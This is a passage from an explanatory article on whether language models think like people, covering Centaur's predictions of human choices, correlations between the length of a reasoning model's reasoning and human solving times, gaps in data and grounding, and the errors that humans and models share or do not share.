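Centaur can do this because the transcript also contains the participant's earlier choices. People repeat choices that were rewarded and fall into habits, and a model can use these patterns without a description of the game. The test with the letter J is a little harsh, because if a transcript shows someone ignoring the instruction for fifty turns, a good predictor should predict that they will ignore it again. The test without instructions is fairer, and it shows that a good fit to human choices can come from statistical regularities in those choices.

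In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play the games itself, so that the history contained its own choices instead of a person's. Its behaviour then differed systematically from people's. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory and found that it could repeat strings of up to 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. Centaur predicts the next choice very well in experiments like those it trained on, but it is much weaker as evidence that the process behind its predictions resembles ours. The base model's own abilities are easy to see once a test differs from Centaur's training data.

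### Time spent on a problem

People take longer over harder problems, and models trained to reason in writing produce more text for them. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues tested whether models write more on the problems that take people longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give that study's main results for the model DeepSeek-R1 on seven tasks. Within a task, the length of the model's reasoning on a problem correlated with the time people took over it, at 0.57 on average. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.97, though with only seven data points. According to MIT News, arithmetic was the easiest task for both people and models, and puzzles about transforming patterns of coloured squares were the hardest.

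The researchers see this as one way reasoning models think like humans, but they don't claim that the models recreate human intelligence. Fedorenko holds this position, although Riley used her work on the brain to argue that language models can't think.

Question length could explain some of the match between the time people take and the length of a model's reasoning. Long questions take people longer to read, and might also lead models to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which tested how people and models choose the best explanation for something, found a correlation of 0.67 between the length of a question and the time people took. The link between human times and the length of a model's reasoning remained highly significant after a correction for question length in at least one model, GPT-OSS-120B. But *Pseudowords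 as probes* (2026) found no general match in tasks with 50 invented words, although one model, o4-mini, wrote more about the items that took people longer.

Vankov and colleagues, whose criticism Hu and Wang summarise, argue that models have simply learned when to be wordy. They point out that a model may write a long text about 2 + 2, and that raising its effort setting hardly improved accuracy on most tasks. Hu and Wang tested this with two open models and found that the correlation with human times was the same at low, medium and high effort. They conclude that training fixes how a model divides its effort between problems. However, the setting barely changed how much the models wrote, and made almost no difference on arithmetic, so Hu and Wang explain that the test can't show whether the correlation depends on the length of the text.

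Their comparisons of different sums are more informative. In 47 of 48 cases, the models wrote more for the harder type of sum, such as one with three numbers instead of two. Carrying clearly slowed people down when the sum was in digits, but not when it was in words, and the length of the larger model's text showed the same difference. A general habit of wordiness wouldn't produce this pattern. Hu and Wang also cite work in which smaller models learned by copying the written reasoning of larger ones. The smaller models kept the style, but their average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The match therefore seems to come from training that rewards correct answers, which would teach a model to write more where writing helps.

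None of this shows that models and people take the same steps. Dujmović, another critic, argued that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism, since a bird and a car both take longer to make longer journeys but move in different ways. In their replies, de Varda and colleagues say that the match is in how much work a problem demands, not in the method for doing it.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared attempts at the same problem and found that people spent less time on the attempts they got wrong, while models wrote more on theirs. When stuck, people tend to guess or give up, while models tend to keep writing. Both take longer on hard problems overall, so the usual comparison between problems doesn't show this difference.

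### Known differences

Language models learn from far more language than people do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, on a common estimate, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as many. The gap may matter less for grammar than for knowledge and reasoning. Van Dijk cites work in which models trained on more realistic amounts of text predicted human brain responses and behaviour just as well as models trained on far more text did. Tenenbaum argues that people and other animals learn so quickly because they start with a brain that builds models of its surroundings. A mouse has no language and very little data, but it can handle objects it has never encountered.

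People also keep learning. Someone who plays a new board game on Monday will usually be better at it on Tuesday because the experience has changed their brain. A standard model's weights stay fixed during use, so it would be no better at the game on Tuesday unless the surrounding program had saved notes from Monday.

Most human concepts also begin with the senses and the body. The Association for Psychological Science's *Investigating Human-Like Processing in Large Language Models* calls it remarkable that models seem to process language so much like people even though they have no perception to ground their concepts. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), by Qihui Xu and colleagues, compares models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The models came close to people on features such as how pleasant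 a thing is, did worse on sensory features, and did worst on movement features, such as how much an action involves the hands or feet. Models also trained on images did better on visual features. So a lack of bodily experience leaves particular gaps, which other kinds of training data can partly fill.

Errors are harder to interpret because models and people make some of the same ones. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) that models, like people, judge an argument partly by how plausible its conclusion is. "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is invalid, but easy to accept because roses are flowers. A model could make this mistake because it reasons as people do, or because it learned from text in which people made the same mistake.

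Mistakes that people don't make are therefore more useful for telling thinking from matching. For example, GPT-4 has trouble with uncommon ciphers, whereas a person who could undo a shift of 13 letters could also undo a shift of 12. Tenenbaum says that OpenAI's o1 could not play tic-tac-toe successfully, although it scored as well as the top 0.1% of American students on the AIME. The abilities behind those two tasks develop together in people, who can play tic-tac-toe years before they can compete in the AIME, but o1 evidently had one without the other.
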